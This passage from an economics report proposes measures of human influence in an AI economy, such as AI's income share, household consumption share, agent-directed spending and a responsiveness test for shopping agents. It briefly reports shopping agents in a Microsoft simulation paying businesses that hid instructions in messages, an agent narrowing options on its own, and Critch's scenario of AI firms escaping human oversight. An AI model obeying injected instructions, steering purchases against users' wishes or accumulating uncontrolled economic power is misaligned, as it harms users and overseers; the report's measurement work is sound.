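Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine that all data centers and AI labs are on an island that trades with the human economy. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus the electricity and human labor it imports. For the United States in 2025, in billions of dollars, they estimate

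AI GDP = 110 (training) + 164 (AI services) − 12 (electricity) − 11 (labor) ≈ 251.

That is about 0.8 percent of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. The estimate relies heavily on assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey infer the amount of computing from electricity use and value it at chip rental prices. They assume that about half of the computing goes to training, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them.

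Adding up spending gives a higher figure. Carpinelli and colleagues report that large technology companies spent more than $275 billion on capital investment in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $370 billion at an annual rate. Adding the $164 billion of AI services brings the total to about $530 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP. This total counts some money twice, because the price of AI services has to cover the cost of the servers. It also includes foreign data centers, imported chips and equipment unrelated to AI, but leaves out smaller companies' data centers.

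AI's share of US income in 2025 was probably around 1 percent. Korinek and McKelvey's measure grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and another year at that pace would bring it to about 2 percent of GDP in 2026. This money goes to the owners of the chips, buildings and models, not to AI systems. Part of it only pays for replacing chips that are wearing out or becoming obsolete.

### Why cheap AI leaves little trace

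AI's share of income depends on its price as well as on how much work it does:

AI share = (price of AI work × amount of AI work) ÷ GDP.

If AI does 100 times as much work and the price per unit of work falls by a factor of 200, spending on AI work halves, for example from $200 billion to $100 billion.

So far, the amount of AI output has grown faster than its price has fallen. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94 percent a year, to about a sixteenth of what it was, while the amount grows about 39-fold, so spending more than doubles. Semiconductor output also grew enormously, but its share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable because each generation of chips was so much cheaper for the same performance.

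The 39-fold figure probably exaggerates the growth in useful work. It is based on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. But the price effect doesn't depend on the exact figure. AI systems could screen most job applications and draft most contracts for a tiny fraction of GDP, so a low AI share of income is weak evidence that people still do the important work.

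The share could also rise abruptly. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that once AI is a close substitute for human workers, buyers may compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The price might then stop falling while the amount of AI work kept growing. A government that used the share as a warning sign might see it stay low for years and then jump.

Measuring quantities would avoid the price effect. Brookings proposes an index of how many tokens, or word fragments, AI systems process in each industry and region, since AI companies already count them. But the index would count a token in a birthday poem the same as one in a decision to fire someone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a narrower measure based on spending, the percentage of AI companies' research budgets that goes to computing. Companies could easily calculate it from their own accounts,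 but cheaper computing would also lower it.

### Models in which AI's share rises and then falls

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, divide income between physical capital, human cognitive work and AI. Output in their model is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)),

where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work and AI is the work of AI software. Physical capital needs instructions from people or AI, and neither input can easily replace the other. They call AI transformative once it can do every essential task without people.

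In a simple model, AI is a perfect substitute for human cognitive work (H), so total cognitive work is S = H + AI, and the elasticity of substitution between S and physical capital (K) is 0.5. With equal weights, output is 2KS ÷ (K + S) and physical capital's share of income is S ÷ (K + S). In the table, AI work grows while human work stays at 1 and physical capital at 1.5.

| AI work | Physical capital's share | People's share | AI's share |
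|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| 9 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

AI's share of income rises to 22 percent and then falls to about 1 percent, even though AI ends up doing 99 percent of the cognitive work. Computers and robots have become the scarce input, so their owners receive nearly all the income. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect AI's share to rise temporarily, then fall once physical capital becomes the bottleneck. They also expect it to fall toward zero if AI remains a tool or automates only some essential tasks, because scarce human work then limits output.

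Their result for transformative AI requires AI work to keep growing faster than physical capital. They also assume that physical capital and total cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run, which conflicts with this requirement. In the example, if physical capital grew in step with cognitive work, capital's share of income would stay at 40 percent and AI would end up with nearly all of the other 60 percent.

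The definition of AI matters just as much. Korinek and McKelvey include the income from AI chips in AI GDP, while Growiec and colleagues count chips as physical capital. In the last row of the table, AI's share could be very large if chips are included, but is about 1 percent if they are not. Anyone who publishes an AI share should therefore report software and computing hardware separately. Yango's model also separates AI capital from physical capital, but households finance both through their savings, so a larger AI share is partly a larger return on those savings.

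### Whom the economy produces for

Kulveit and colleagues start from US consumer spending of about 70 percent of GDP. They fear that almost all economic activity could eventually serve AI operations, such as building huge computing facilities for purposes that don't matter to people. The corresponding ratio is

household consumption share = household consumption ÷ GDP.

A falling share could mean that the economy is producing less for people, but it could also mean that people are investing in their future. A faster-growing economy needs more investment to keep its capital in proportion to its output:

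investment ÷ GDP = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × (capital ÷ GDP).

Suppose capital stays at three times GDP and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Growth of 2 percent a year then requires investment of 21 percent of GDP, while growth of 10 percent requires 45 percent. If the extra 24 points came out of household consumption, its share of GDP would fall from, say, 70 percent to 46 percent, even if all the new machines were meant to make things people would want later. In an ordinary investment boom, consumption eventually grows faster because of the new capital. It would be more worrying if the share stayed low after growth slowed, or if consumption stagnated while investment kept rising.

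Households' share of output can be low for reasons other than AI. In China, households have consumed only about 35 to 40 percent of GDP for most of the past two decades. They save a lot and receive a fairly small part of national income, while companies and the state invest heavily. The low share may partly reflect limited household influence, since officials and state banks decide much of what China builds. But it dates from before modern AI, and Chinese households' consumption has grown greatly in absolute terms. Changes within a country are therefore more informative than comparisons between countries, especially because some governments provide health care and schooling that households elsewhere buy.

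The US data-center boom has hardly changed consumption's share of GDP so far. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualized GDP growth at 3.4 percent, while consumer spending grew by 3.8 percent, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Those figures imply that the share rose slightly. In November the Bureau raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3 percent, according to Revell's *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter* (2026). Consumption growth was revised to 4.2 percent, according to HeadTopics' Japanese news report *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026). If relative prices were unchanged, the revised figures imply that the share fell by less than 0.02 percentage points in the quarter.

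The share is so stable partly because the United States imports so many of its servers. Suppose households consume 70 percent of a $31 trillion GDP. If the country makes an extra $450 billion of servers at home, GDP rises and the share drops to 69 percent. If it imports them, GDP and the share stay the same, though the country has just as many new data centers. Dividing consumption by everything that households, companies and government buy, including imports, would solve this problem, because that ratio falls by about one point in both cases.

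The share also doesn't distinguish homes from data centers, since both count as investment. In the third quarter, housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent while investment in information processing equipment grew by 37.4 percent. Rainey writes that data centers squeezed out home building, whereas Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the decline to high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing for data centers keeps interest rates high. A measure of whom the economy produces for should therefore track housing and data centers separately.

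### Whose consumption it is

The household share could stay at 70 percent while most households consumed less and less of the total. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) attributes 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending to the top fifth of US earners, with a central estimate of 59 percent. By that central estimate, the other four-fifths of earners consume about 29 percent of GDP. If the top fifth's share of consumer spending rose to 80 percent, the other four-fifths would consume only 14 percent of GDP, even if the household share didn't change. But the estimates vary so widely that only a large shift would be easy to detect.

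HeadTopics reports that the latest growth in consumption came mainly from richer households, whose wealth had grown as share prices rose. Other households have been saving less and drawing on their savings. In the third quarter of 2025, households' outlays rose by $342 billion while their disposable income rose by only $156 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Visual Essay* (2026). Consumption paid for out of savings or borrowing can therefore keep households' share of output up for some time after their incomes have weakened.

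How much a falling labor share would reduce consumption depends on what owners of capital do with their income. Chen models it as

consumption ÷ output = c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s),

where s is the labor share and c is the fraction of labor income that people spend. If c is 0.8, a drop in the labor share from 60 to 30 percent lowers consumption from 56 to 38 percent of output. But the formula assumes that people then spend only 20 percent of capital income. If they spent 90 percent of labor income and 60 percent of capital income, consumption would fall only from 78 to 69 percent.

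Chen also defines "Ghost GDP" as output growth minus growth in labor income. This is the percentage rate at which the labor share is falling, so tracking it alongside the labor share would add no information.

### Living costs as a warning sign

Absolute disempowerment could be measured by whether people can afford food, energy and housing. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output grows. Real wages (wages divided by a consumer price index) might not show this if AI made many other things much cheaper.

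Suppose a household spends half its money on necessities (food, energy and housing) and half on everything else. Necessities become 50 percent more expensive, everything else becomes 60 percent cheaper, and the household's pay stays the same. The price of its original basket falls by 5 percent (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.95), so its real wage rises by about 5 percent. But the same pay now buys a third less if spent on necessities. For a poorer household that spends 80 percent of its money on necessities, the original basket would become 28 percent more expensive.

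A separate index for necessities would detect this, but it would also give false alarms about AI. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) reports that US consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.3 percent excluding food and energy. In the third quarter, the rates were 2.1 percent overall and 2.5 percent excluding food and energy. Boston 25 News attributes the higher energy prices to fighting with Iran. Roytburg quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who described real pay in the second quarter as "flat to slight contraction". An index of necessities would have correctly warned of trouble in the spring, but AI did not cause it.

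AI's electricity use is still small. Korinek and McKelvey's figure for 2025 is $12 billion, about 0.04 percent of GDP, though demand from data centers could still raise electricity prices locally. If electricity and land became expensive only where data centers cluster, that would be better evidence that people and AI are competing for them. Housing costs are harder to attribute, because AI investment may raise them everywhere by raising interest rates.

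The index should also compare living costs with all of a household's dependable income, including benefits and dividends, because wages would be irrelevant in an economy where few people work. The most useful figure would be the percentage of households that can cover a fixed basket of food, energy and housing from that income. Like other poverty figures, it would lag and would not measure relative disempowerment.

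### Both ratios in the five cases

The table shows what the two ratios might look like after growth has settled down. AI's share includes income from AI chips.

| Case | AI's share of income | Household consumption share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary productivity growth | Low or moderate | Roughly stable |
| Broad ownership | Probably high | High |
| Narrow ownership | Probably high | Low if the owners save most of their income |
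| Paper ownership | Probably high | High if the owners still receive and spend the income |
| AI ownership | Rising | Falling as AI systems keep more of the income |

AI's share of income is mainly useful for distinguishing ordinary productivity growth from the other cases. It could fail even at that, because the share may be low in all five cases if AI work becomes very cheap or human work remains a bottleneck.

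The household share is better at detecting AI ownership. Growiec and colleagues consider an economy in which AI systems own capital alongside people, and expect the human-owned share to become negligible. They also expect inequality among people to decline after an initial rise, so falling inequality could accompany a severe loss of human influence. Household consumption would keep shrinking relative to output, if statisticians counted the AI-owned part. But the household share can also be low because a few people own everything. If those owners consume only a fifth of their income, the household share is 20 percent, unless taxes and transfers move some of the money to others.

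The hardest case for both ratios is when people own AI-run companies on paper but do not control what they make. Suppose people receive all the profits from these companies, and household spending is 70 percent of GDP, as it is in the United States now. The household share will still be 70 percent if AI systems decide what to make and people can only buy what is on offer. AI's share of income will be high, but it would be just as high if the same people owned the same machines and could change what they produced. Neither ratio measures who chooses the purchases, which is part of the difference between the two cases.

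## The share of spending and transactions directed by AI agents

AI agents have begun to choose and pay for things on people's behalf. Agent-directed spending means purchases or payments in which an AI system, and not a person, chooses what to buy, from whom or at what price. Its share of all spending is

agent-directed share = value of purchases that AI agents choose ÷ value of all purchases.

AI agents made well under 1 percent of online purchases in late 2026. Simpler software has directed much larger shares of stock trading and online advertising for years, so researchers can use those markets to check whether a high share means people have lost influence.

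### Degrees of delegation

Suppose someone's washing machine breaks. If an AI assistant recommends three new ones and the person buys one, the spending is not agent-directed, because the person still chooses. If the person asks for a quiet machine under $600 and an agent buys it, the spending is agent-directed. It is also agent-directed if an agent with free access to the person's bank account decides on its own that the household needs a new machine and how much to spend, but the person then has much less influence. The metric that Kulveit and colleagues call unsupervised AI spending is closest to this last case.

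Who completes a purchase matters less than how much of the decision the person made. A person who always buys the assistant's top recommendation without looking at the others is choosing in name only. Someone who names an exact model and lets an agent find the cheapest seller still makes most of the decision, although the agent chooses the seller and pays. A useful record of a purchase would therefore include what the person specified, such as the product, the price limit or the seller.

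### What to divide by

An agent might make 1,000 one-cent payments for data in the same month that its owner pays $2,000 in rent. The agent then accounts for 99.9 percent of those transactions and 0.5 percent of their value.

Real agent payments can be just as small. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that Allium, a blockchain data company, counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about 5 cents each. About 17,000 ordinary online orders of $218 would match that total. For studying what the economy produces, agents' share of spending is usually a better measure than their share of transactions, but it can miss the influence of small payments, such as a five-cent credit check that could decide who gets an apartment.

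Adding household, business and financial market transactions together would also be misleading, because the same shares can be traded many times a year. Suppose households spend $22 trillion a year, businesses spend $20 trillion on supplies, and investors trade $150 trillion of shares. If software directs 0.2 percent of household spending, 1 percent of business purchases and 60 percent of share trading, it directs 47 percent of the total. If agents then took over all household purchases, that figure would rise only to 58 percent. Statisticians should therefore report the three separately.

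Most of the 2026 figures cover household shopping. Business purchasing is harder to see from outside, and a lot of it was automatic before modern AI. A supermarket's stock system, for example, may reorder milk whenever the shelf runs low. (What AI systems decide inside companies belongs to the next section.)

### Older automation as a control

The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2010 that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, was typically estimated at half of US share volume or more. These estimates excluded other kinds of algorithmic trading. Investors still made most of the decisions that mattered to them. A pension fund could choose to sell its oil shares, for example, while software split the order and timed each piece. High-frequency traders hold shares so briefly that they can account for half of all trading while owning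 hardly any of the shares.

People have sometimes briefly lost control of automated trading. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. But the share of trading done by computers was also high on the days before and after, so tracking it would not have helped anyone foresee the failure.

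Automated auctions account for around 90 percent of US spending on online display ads, according to the research firm eMarketer. While a web page loads, software decides how much an advertiser will bid to show an ad to that visitor. Advertisers set the budget and the audience, but they lost track of where their ads appeared. A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade group, found that an average campaign ran on 44,000 websites and that about 15 percent of the money went to sites that existed mainly to carry ads. No marketing manager would have picked most of those sites. Within roughly a year of the study's release, advertisers cut the share going to such sites to about 6 percent while still buying through automated auctions. They regained much of the influence they had lost, even though the automated share of spending stayed high.

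Automated transfers also dominate stablecoins, digital tokens that companies try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. In April 2024, Visa and Allium counted about $2.2 trillion of stablecoin transfers. Only $149 billion, or 7 percent, remained after they filtered out bots, large automated traders and other activity that did not look like ordinary payments. Much of the excluded volume was the same money moving repeatedly, so it is very weak evidence of whether households could still buy what they wanted.

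These precedents make a high agent-directed share weak evidence of lost influence. Suppose a high share has a probability of 0.9 if people have lost influence and 0.8 if they have not. Observing a high share then raises a 10 percent estimate of lost influence only to about 11 percent. Trading algorithms are an imperfect comparison because they work toward goals that people set, while a general AI agent could also choose the goal. But the share is the same whether people or agents choose the goals, so it can't show when agents start choosing them.

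### The 2026 shopping season

The largest figures from the 2026 shopping season measure AI's influence on shopping rather than purchases by agents. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week through Cyber Monday. That is 21 percent of the total, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), which adds that the estimates combine Salesforce's data with outside data and assumptions about the market.

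"Influence" can mean as little as a product recommendation. A year earlier, Salesforce credited AI with influencing 20 percent of orders through channels that included personalized recommendations, which online shops have offered for many years. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) nevertheless described the newly forecast sales as ones that AI agents "could account for". Only 8 percent of consumers in Salesforce's survey had ever let AI make a purchase for them. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, a Salesforce analyst says shoppers use AI more for research and finding deals.

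Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counts visits to US online shops by people who clicked a link in an AI service. These visits rose 91 percent from the year before and were 72 percent more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe does not give AI's share of visits or revenue, and that Adobe sells a product that helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) cites a conflicting result from the analytics company Quantum Metric, which found that 3.01 percent of AI-referred visits led to a purchase, against 3.82 percent of all visits. Both companies mostly counted people who did their own buying rather than leaving it to an AI agent.

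*Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders placed by agents, which Forter identifies while checking online shops' orders for fraud. It reports 197 times as many agent orders from November 26 to 30 as in the 2025 peak season, but does not give their share of all orders. If agents had placed one in 100,000 orders in 2025, and all orders had grown by the same 19 percent as the money Forter approved, agents would still have placed only about one order in 600 in 2026. The multiple is also unstable. COINTURK gives Forter's figure for Thanksgiving through Sunday as 115, so either agent orders were extraordinarily high on Monday or Forter calculated the two figures against different periods.

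iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that agents made 0.4 percent of online shopping transactions worldwide and 0.2 percent of the total value. By those figures, the average agent purchase was about half the size of other purchases. Forter found that agent orders were larger, averaging $218 compared with $98 for direct purchases. Bain and Forter must be covering different purchases. At Forter's relative order sizes, 0.4 percent of transactions would be about 0.9 percent of value.

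Shoppers used AI agents to order about $20 million of goods through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). That is about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Link carries only part of Stripe's agent payments, but even ten times as much would be only 0.5 percent.

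Agents' share of online shopping probably fell on Black Friday, although Stripe called it a record day for agent spending. Agent spending through Stripe's Link was 95 percent higher than on the previous Friday, while all US online shopping rose 245 percent, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe. If both grew at the same rates elsewhere, agents' share fell by more than 40 percent. People may have delegated routine purchases but done their Christmas shopping themselves, which would fit a survey by the marketing company Zeta in which only 9 percent would let AI buy gifts without their review.

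| What someone counted | Share | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bot visits to shopping sites on Black Friday | 27% | Salesforce data |
| Online sales that AI influenced | 21% | Salesforce forecast |
| Consumers who have let AI buy something | 8% | Salesforce survey |
| Online purchases that agents made | 0.4% | Bain estimate |
| Value of online purchases that agents made | 0.2% | Bain estimate |
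| Agent orders through Link, relative to Stripe's 2025 payments | about 0.05% | Payment records |

The bot figure comes from Moneycab's *Salesforce* (2026) and includes bots that never buy anything. The survey figure is higher than the spending figures partly because it includes anyone who has made even one purchase through an agent. If 8 percent of shoppers let an agent make one purchase in fifty, agents make 0.16 percent of purchases. The payments company Global Payments reports that 39 percent of shoppers in China have bought something through an agent, but this figure also includes people who did so only once.

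All of these companies gain if retailers believe that agents are taking over shopping, so their low figures are more credible than their high ones. Stripe, for example, would have benefited from reporting a larger number. COINTURK also reports that Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that 55 percent of the retailers it studied had received orders from agents, but put agents' share of purchases at well under 1 percent.

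If online shopping makes up about 6 percent of US household spending and Bain's global estimate applies to the US, AI agents directed about one in every 8,000 dollars that US households spent.

### What payment systems record

Payment companies have designed systems that let agents pay, and these could become a source of statistics. They record different things.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, records authorization most fully. It uses signed digital statements called mandates. A person who is present signs the exact contents of the shopping cart, while a person who will be away signs conditions beforehand, such as a price limit, and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them. A statistician with access to the mandates could separate purchases that people approved individually from purchases under standing instructions. The records would not show whether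 the person read the cart before signing, or whether the AI had suggested everything in it.

The x402 protocol records much less. When software requests a paid service, the seller's server returns a price, and the software signs a transfer from a stablecoin wallet. The signature proves that someone or something with the wallet's key approved the payment. It does not show who owns the wallet, what the owner wanted, or whether the software was an AI agent or a simple script.

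Visa and Mastercard focus on identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognize it, while Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces card numbers with tokens issued for a particular agent. Both systems could help banks count agents' purchases, but neither shows how much the agent decided.

Retailers could supply some of the missing data. *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart lets shoppers set spending limits for an agent, approve its purchases and see in their history which ones it made. If many retailers published totals from such records, researchers could estimate how much spending agents direct and how much of it people approve item by item.

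Statistics based on protocols would miss many purchases, however, because agents can also use a shop's ordinary web pages. Forter found that 85 percent of agent orders went through protocols in the week of September 7, 2026, but only 20 percent in the week of November 23. Between those weeks, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that fills in web forms as a person would and soon placed about half of all agent orders on Forter's network. Agent orders there grew 16-fold over roughly the same period. If the week of September 7 had about as many agent orders as the first week of the month, orders through protocols grew less than fourfold. An official series based on protocol records would have missed most of the growth.

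Legal terms also make unauthorized spending hard to count. Target's terms treat whatever an agent buys for a shopper as authorized by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. This rule determines who pays for a mistake, but a statistician who used it as a definition would count no unauthorized spending at Target, even if agents bought things shoppers hadn't asked for. *The Agentic Economy* lists the completeness of audit logs among the data that researchers still lack worldwide, and even a complete log would need to be compared with what the person asked for.

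### Whether agents buy what people want

Visa tested 22 shopping agents by having each make 15 purchases of a television, a laptop or a hair-care device. Only 57 percent of these purchases matched what the user needed, iProUP reports. Visa sells payment services for agents, so it had little reason to make them look bad, though it benefits if shoppers feel they need protection.

In *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Reuters gave the AI agent Muse a $200 budget in November 2026 and asked it to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse asked for approval before each purchase, so a record of the purchases would show full human approval, but the agent had already narrowed the choices. It set itself a $60 limit for athletic shoes and suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the reporter prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell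 plenty of shoes for less than $60. Amazon and some other retailers blocked the agent, so it never presented their products for approval.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. In their experiments, 100 customer agents looked for goods and services from 300 business agents, and the researchers compared each result with the best available match. The leading models came close to the best result when a perfect search gave them the right options, but did much worse when they had to find and compare more options themselves. All the models strongly favored the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Some models also sent their customers' money to businesses that hid instructions in their messages. These models are now old, and newer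 ones may do better, but the experiment shows how a market could come to reward fast replies even though no customer asked for them.

For Project Deal (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade real goods for them. The agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated with one another without checking back. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, an average of about $22 per deal. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. Those participants got worse deals on average but rated them about as fair as other participants rated theirs. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices it got. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they traded cheap items, so the results may not apply to rent or insurance. But they suggest that people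 may not notice when an agent gets them a worse deal.

Stripe's chief economist said that consumers who use agents seem satisfied, but the results of Project Deal suggest that satisfaction is poor evidence that agents do what people want.

### When people adopt the AI's decision as their own

People can also let AI decide what to do and then do it themselves, which payment records would not show. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool that classifies and summarizes conversations without showing researchers the raw text. They rated each conversation for whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values.

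The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's messages word for word. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Because they could usually see only the conversation, they mostly measured the potential for harm and could confirm actual harm in only a few cases.

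These were personal messages, not purchases, so the rate can't be applied to shopping. The study's definition still applies to purchases because it includes actions taken on a person's behalf. Under that definition, an agent's purchase reduces a person's influence if it conflicts with their values, but deferring to an agent doesn't by itself. Users in the study also gave higher than average approval ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, which is another reason not to measure influence by satisfaction.

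### A better measure

A direct test would change what the person wants and see whether the agent's purchases change. A tester could give an agent the same task twice, with only one wish altered. For wishes A and B,

responsiveness = P(agent buys A | person wants A) − P(agent buys A | person wants B).

Suppose an agent buys an easily repairable phone 80 percent of the time when the person wants one, and 20 percent of the time when the person would rather have a thin phone. Its responsiveness is 0.6. Another agent might buy the repairable phone 80 percent of the time whatever the person wants, perhaps because the agent's maker earns a higher commission on it. Its responsiveness would be zero, even though most buyers who wanted a repairable phone would be happy with the agent. The worry about commissions is realistic, since ENTER.CO relays a report that they would be the main source of income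 for personal agents such as Muse.

Visa's 57 percent is an average of how often agents bought something suitable, so it can't be used to distinguish these two agents. A similar test could distinguish them by comparing purchases made under two sets of wishes. With 330 purchases under each set, random variation would usually change the measured responsiveness by less than about 8 percentage points if the purchases were independent. The variation would be somewhat larger in practice because purchases by the same agent resemble each other. Testers would have to hide that they were testing, because companies could otherwise tune their agents to pass.

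The results also need a human baseline, because people don't always buy what they say they want. If people who shop for themselves score 0.7, an agent that scores 0.6 has reduced their influence only slightly. Testers should also record what each person wants before that person talks to the agent. Otherwise, an agent that persuades someone to want a thin phone and then buys one would get a perfect score.

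Responsiveness can be combined with the agent-directed share:

unresponsive share = agent-directed share × (1 − responsiveness).

Agents could direct 80 percent of spending in one country with a responsiveness of 0.95, and 20 percent in another with a responsiveness of 0.3. The unresponsive share would then be 4 percent in the first country and 14 percent in the second, even though the first would look four times worse by the raw share.

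Data on how often people cancel or change an agent's purchases would show how much control they have outside a test. The number of these overrides is hard to interpret, since few people will overrule an agent that does well or one whose work they never check. The share of attempts that succeed would be more useful. People who try to override 50 purchases and succeed with 45 still have a lot of control, but they don't if they succeed with only 5. This measure would still miss cases where people don't object to a missing option because they don't know it exists.

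Unauthorized spending should include any purchase outside a person's instructions, regardless of the shop's terms of service. Knight Capital's runaway orders would count under this definition, but most high-frequency trading would not. An auditor could ask a sample of account holders which purchases they had requested, approved or allowed under a limit. Purchases made under instructions as broad as "buy whatever we need" should be counted separately, because they are legally authorized but let the agent choose the goal.

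### Agent-directed spending in the five cases

| Case | Agent-directed share | Whether purchases follow people's wishes | Spending that no person authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary productivity growth | Low or high | Yes | Little |
| Broad ownership | Probably high | Yes | Little |
| Narrow ownership | Probably high | Yes, but most people have little to spend | Little |
| Paper ownership | Probably high | Companies' purchases do not follow their owners' wishes | Little in law, much in practice |
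| AI ownership | Rising | Not for purchases AI systems make for themselves | Growing |

The raw share could be high in any of the five cases, and it could rise quickly under ordinary productivity growth simply because people dislike shopping. Responsiveness is more informative, especially for distinguishing broad ownership from paper ownership. But tests would have to cover purchases by companies as well as households, because under paper ownership a household's agent may faithfully pick the best phone on offer while AI systems decide which phones anyone makes. Testers could ask shareholders to change an instruction, for example to stop buying from a certain supplier, and check whether the company's orders change.

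Measuring responsiveness doesn't show whether ownership is concentrated among a few people. An agent may perfectly follow every instruction from a person with five dollars a day and still have almost no effect on what the economy produces. Analysts would also need figures on how household consumption is divided between rich and poor.

AI ownership would be hardest to detect in automated stablecoin payments. If an AI system held its own stablecoins and paid through x402, its transactions would look like those from any other wallet. Investigators would have to trace wallets to people or companies and add up the amounts they could not trace. The sums are tiny for now. All the blockchain payments that Allium counted in the third quarter of 2026 equaled about one dollar for every two million dollars of US GDP that quarter, and people may have authorized some or all of them.

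## AI-run firms and corporate decisions made by AI

People use "AI-run firm" to mean at least four things: a business with no employees, a business where AI handles daily operations, a business where AI makes the strategic decisions, and a business with no human owner. Firms often fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A self-employed photographer has no employees, and a Dutch foundation, not a person, owns the company that runs most IKEA stores, but neither arrangement involves AI. AI could also choose a carmaker's models, factories and suppliers while the company still had 50,000 assembly workers and a million human shareholders.

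Here, an AI-run firm is one where AI systems make the strategic decisions, whoever legally owns it, because those decisions matter most for human influence. *The Agentic Economy* suggests a criterion in its ideal of "human sovereignty", under which people set goals, set limits, interpret exceptions and make the final override. A supermarket where AI sets prices and reorders stock is not AI-run if people still do those four things. If AI also chooses the goals, the supermarket is AI-run even if it employs thousands of people.

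### Why counting firms misleads

The US Census Bureau counts about 30 million businesses with no employees. They are a large majority of American businesses but make under 4 percent of sales. More than two million companies are registered in Delaware, about twice the state's population, and many exist only to hold a patent, a building or a pool of loans. The United States would have looked highly automated long before modern AI if automation were measured by counting businesses without employees.

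A count of truly AI-run firms would also be misleading, because it would depend on how businesses are registered. An AI agent that runs 1,000 web shops could put them all in one company or register a company for each. Registering them separately would make the count 1,000 times higher, even though the shops would sell the same goods.

Weighting firms by size helps, but the choice of weight can reverse the result. The table shows three invented AI-run firms. All figures are in billions of dollars, and all except assets are per year. Value added is revenue minus the cost of inputs.

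| Firm | Revenue | Purchases of inputs | Value added | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | 100 | 98 | 2 | 5 |
| Drug developer | 20 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Property fund | 5 | 1 | 4 | 100 |

The wholesaler accounts for 80 percent of the three firms' revenue and 95 percent of their purchases, but only 9 percent of their value added and 4 percent of their assets. Value added is the best measure of how much AI-run firms produce, since it adds up to GDP without counting the same goods twice. Purchases are a closer measure of influence, because suppliers make what their customers order. But a wholesaler mostly passes on other people's orders, so its purchases overstate how much it decides. Assets are the best guide to future influence, since whoever runs the property fund will decide what stands on its land in twenty years.

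### Firms that trade mainly with one another

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and finally its chief executive with machines, because each replacement is more profitable. Its batteries first go into family cars, and later into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Banks run by algorithms lend money to all of these companies. Such an economy could show excellent growth even with no people left in it.

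*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario in which companies buy AI management software, and the most automated ones come to deal mainly with each other because they can work faster that way. Critch calls the resulting network a production web. Each company maximizes production in its own industry, and people gradually lose the ability to follow or regulate what the companies do. The network eventually uses up things people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, although nobody planned it.

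This suggests measuring how much AI-run firms sell to each other:

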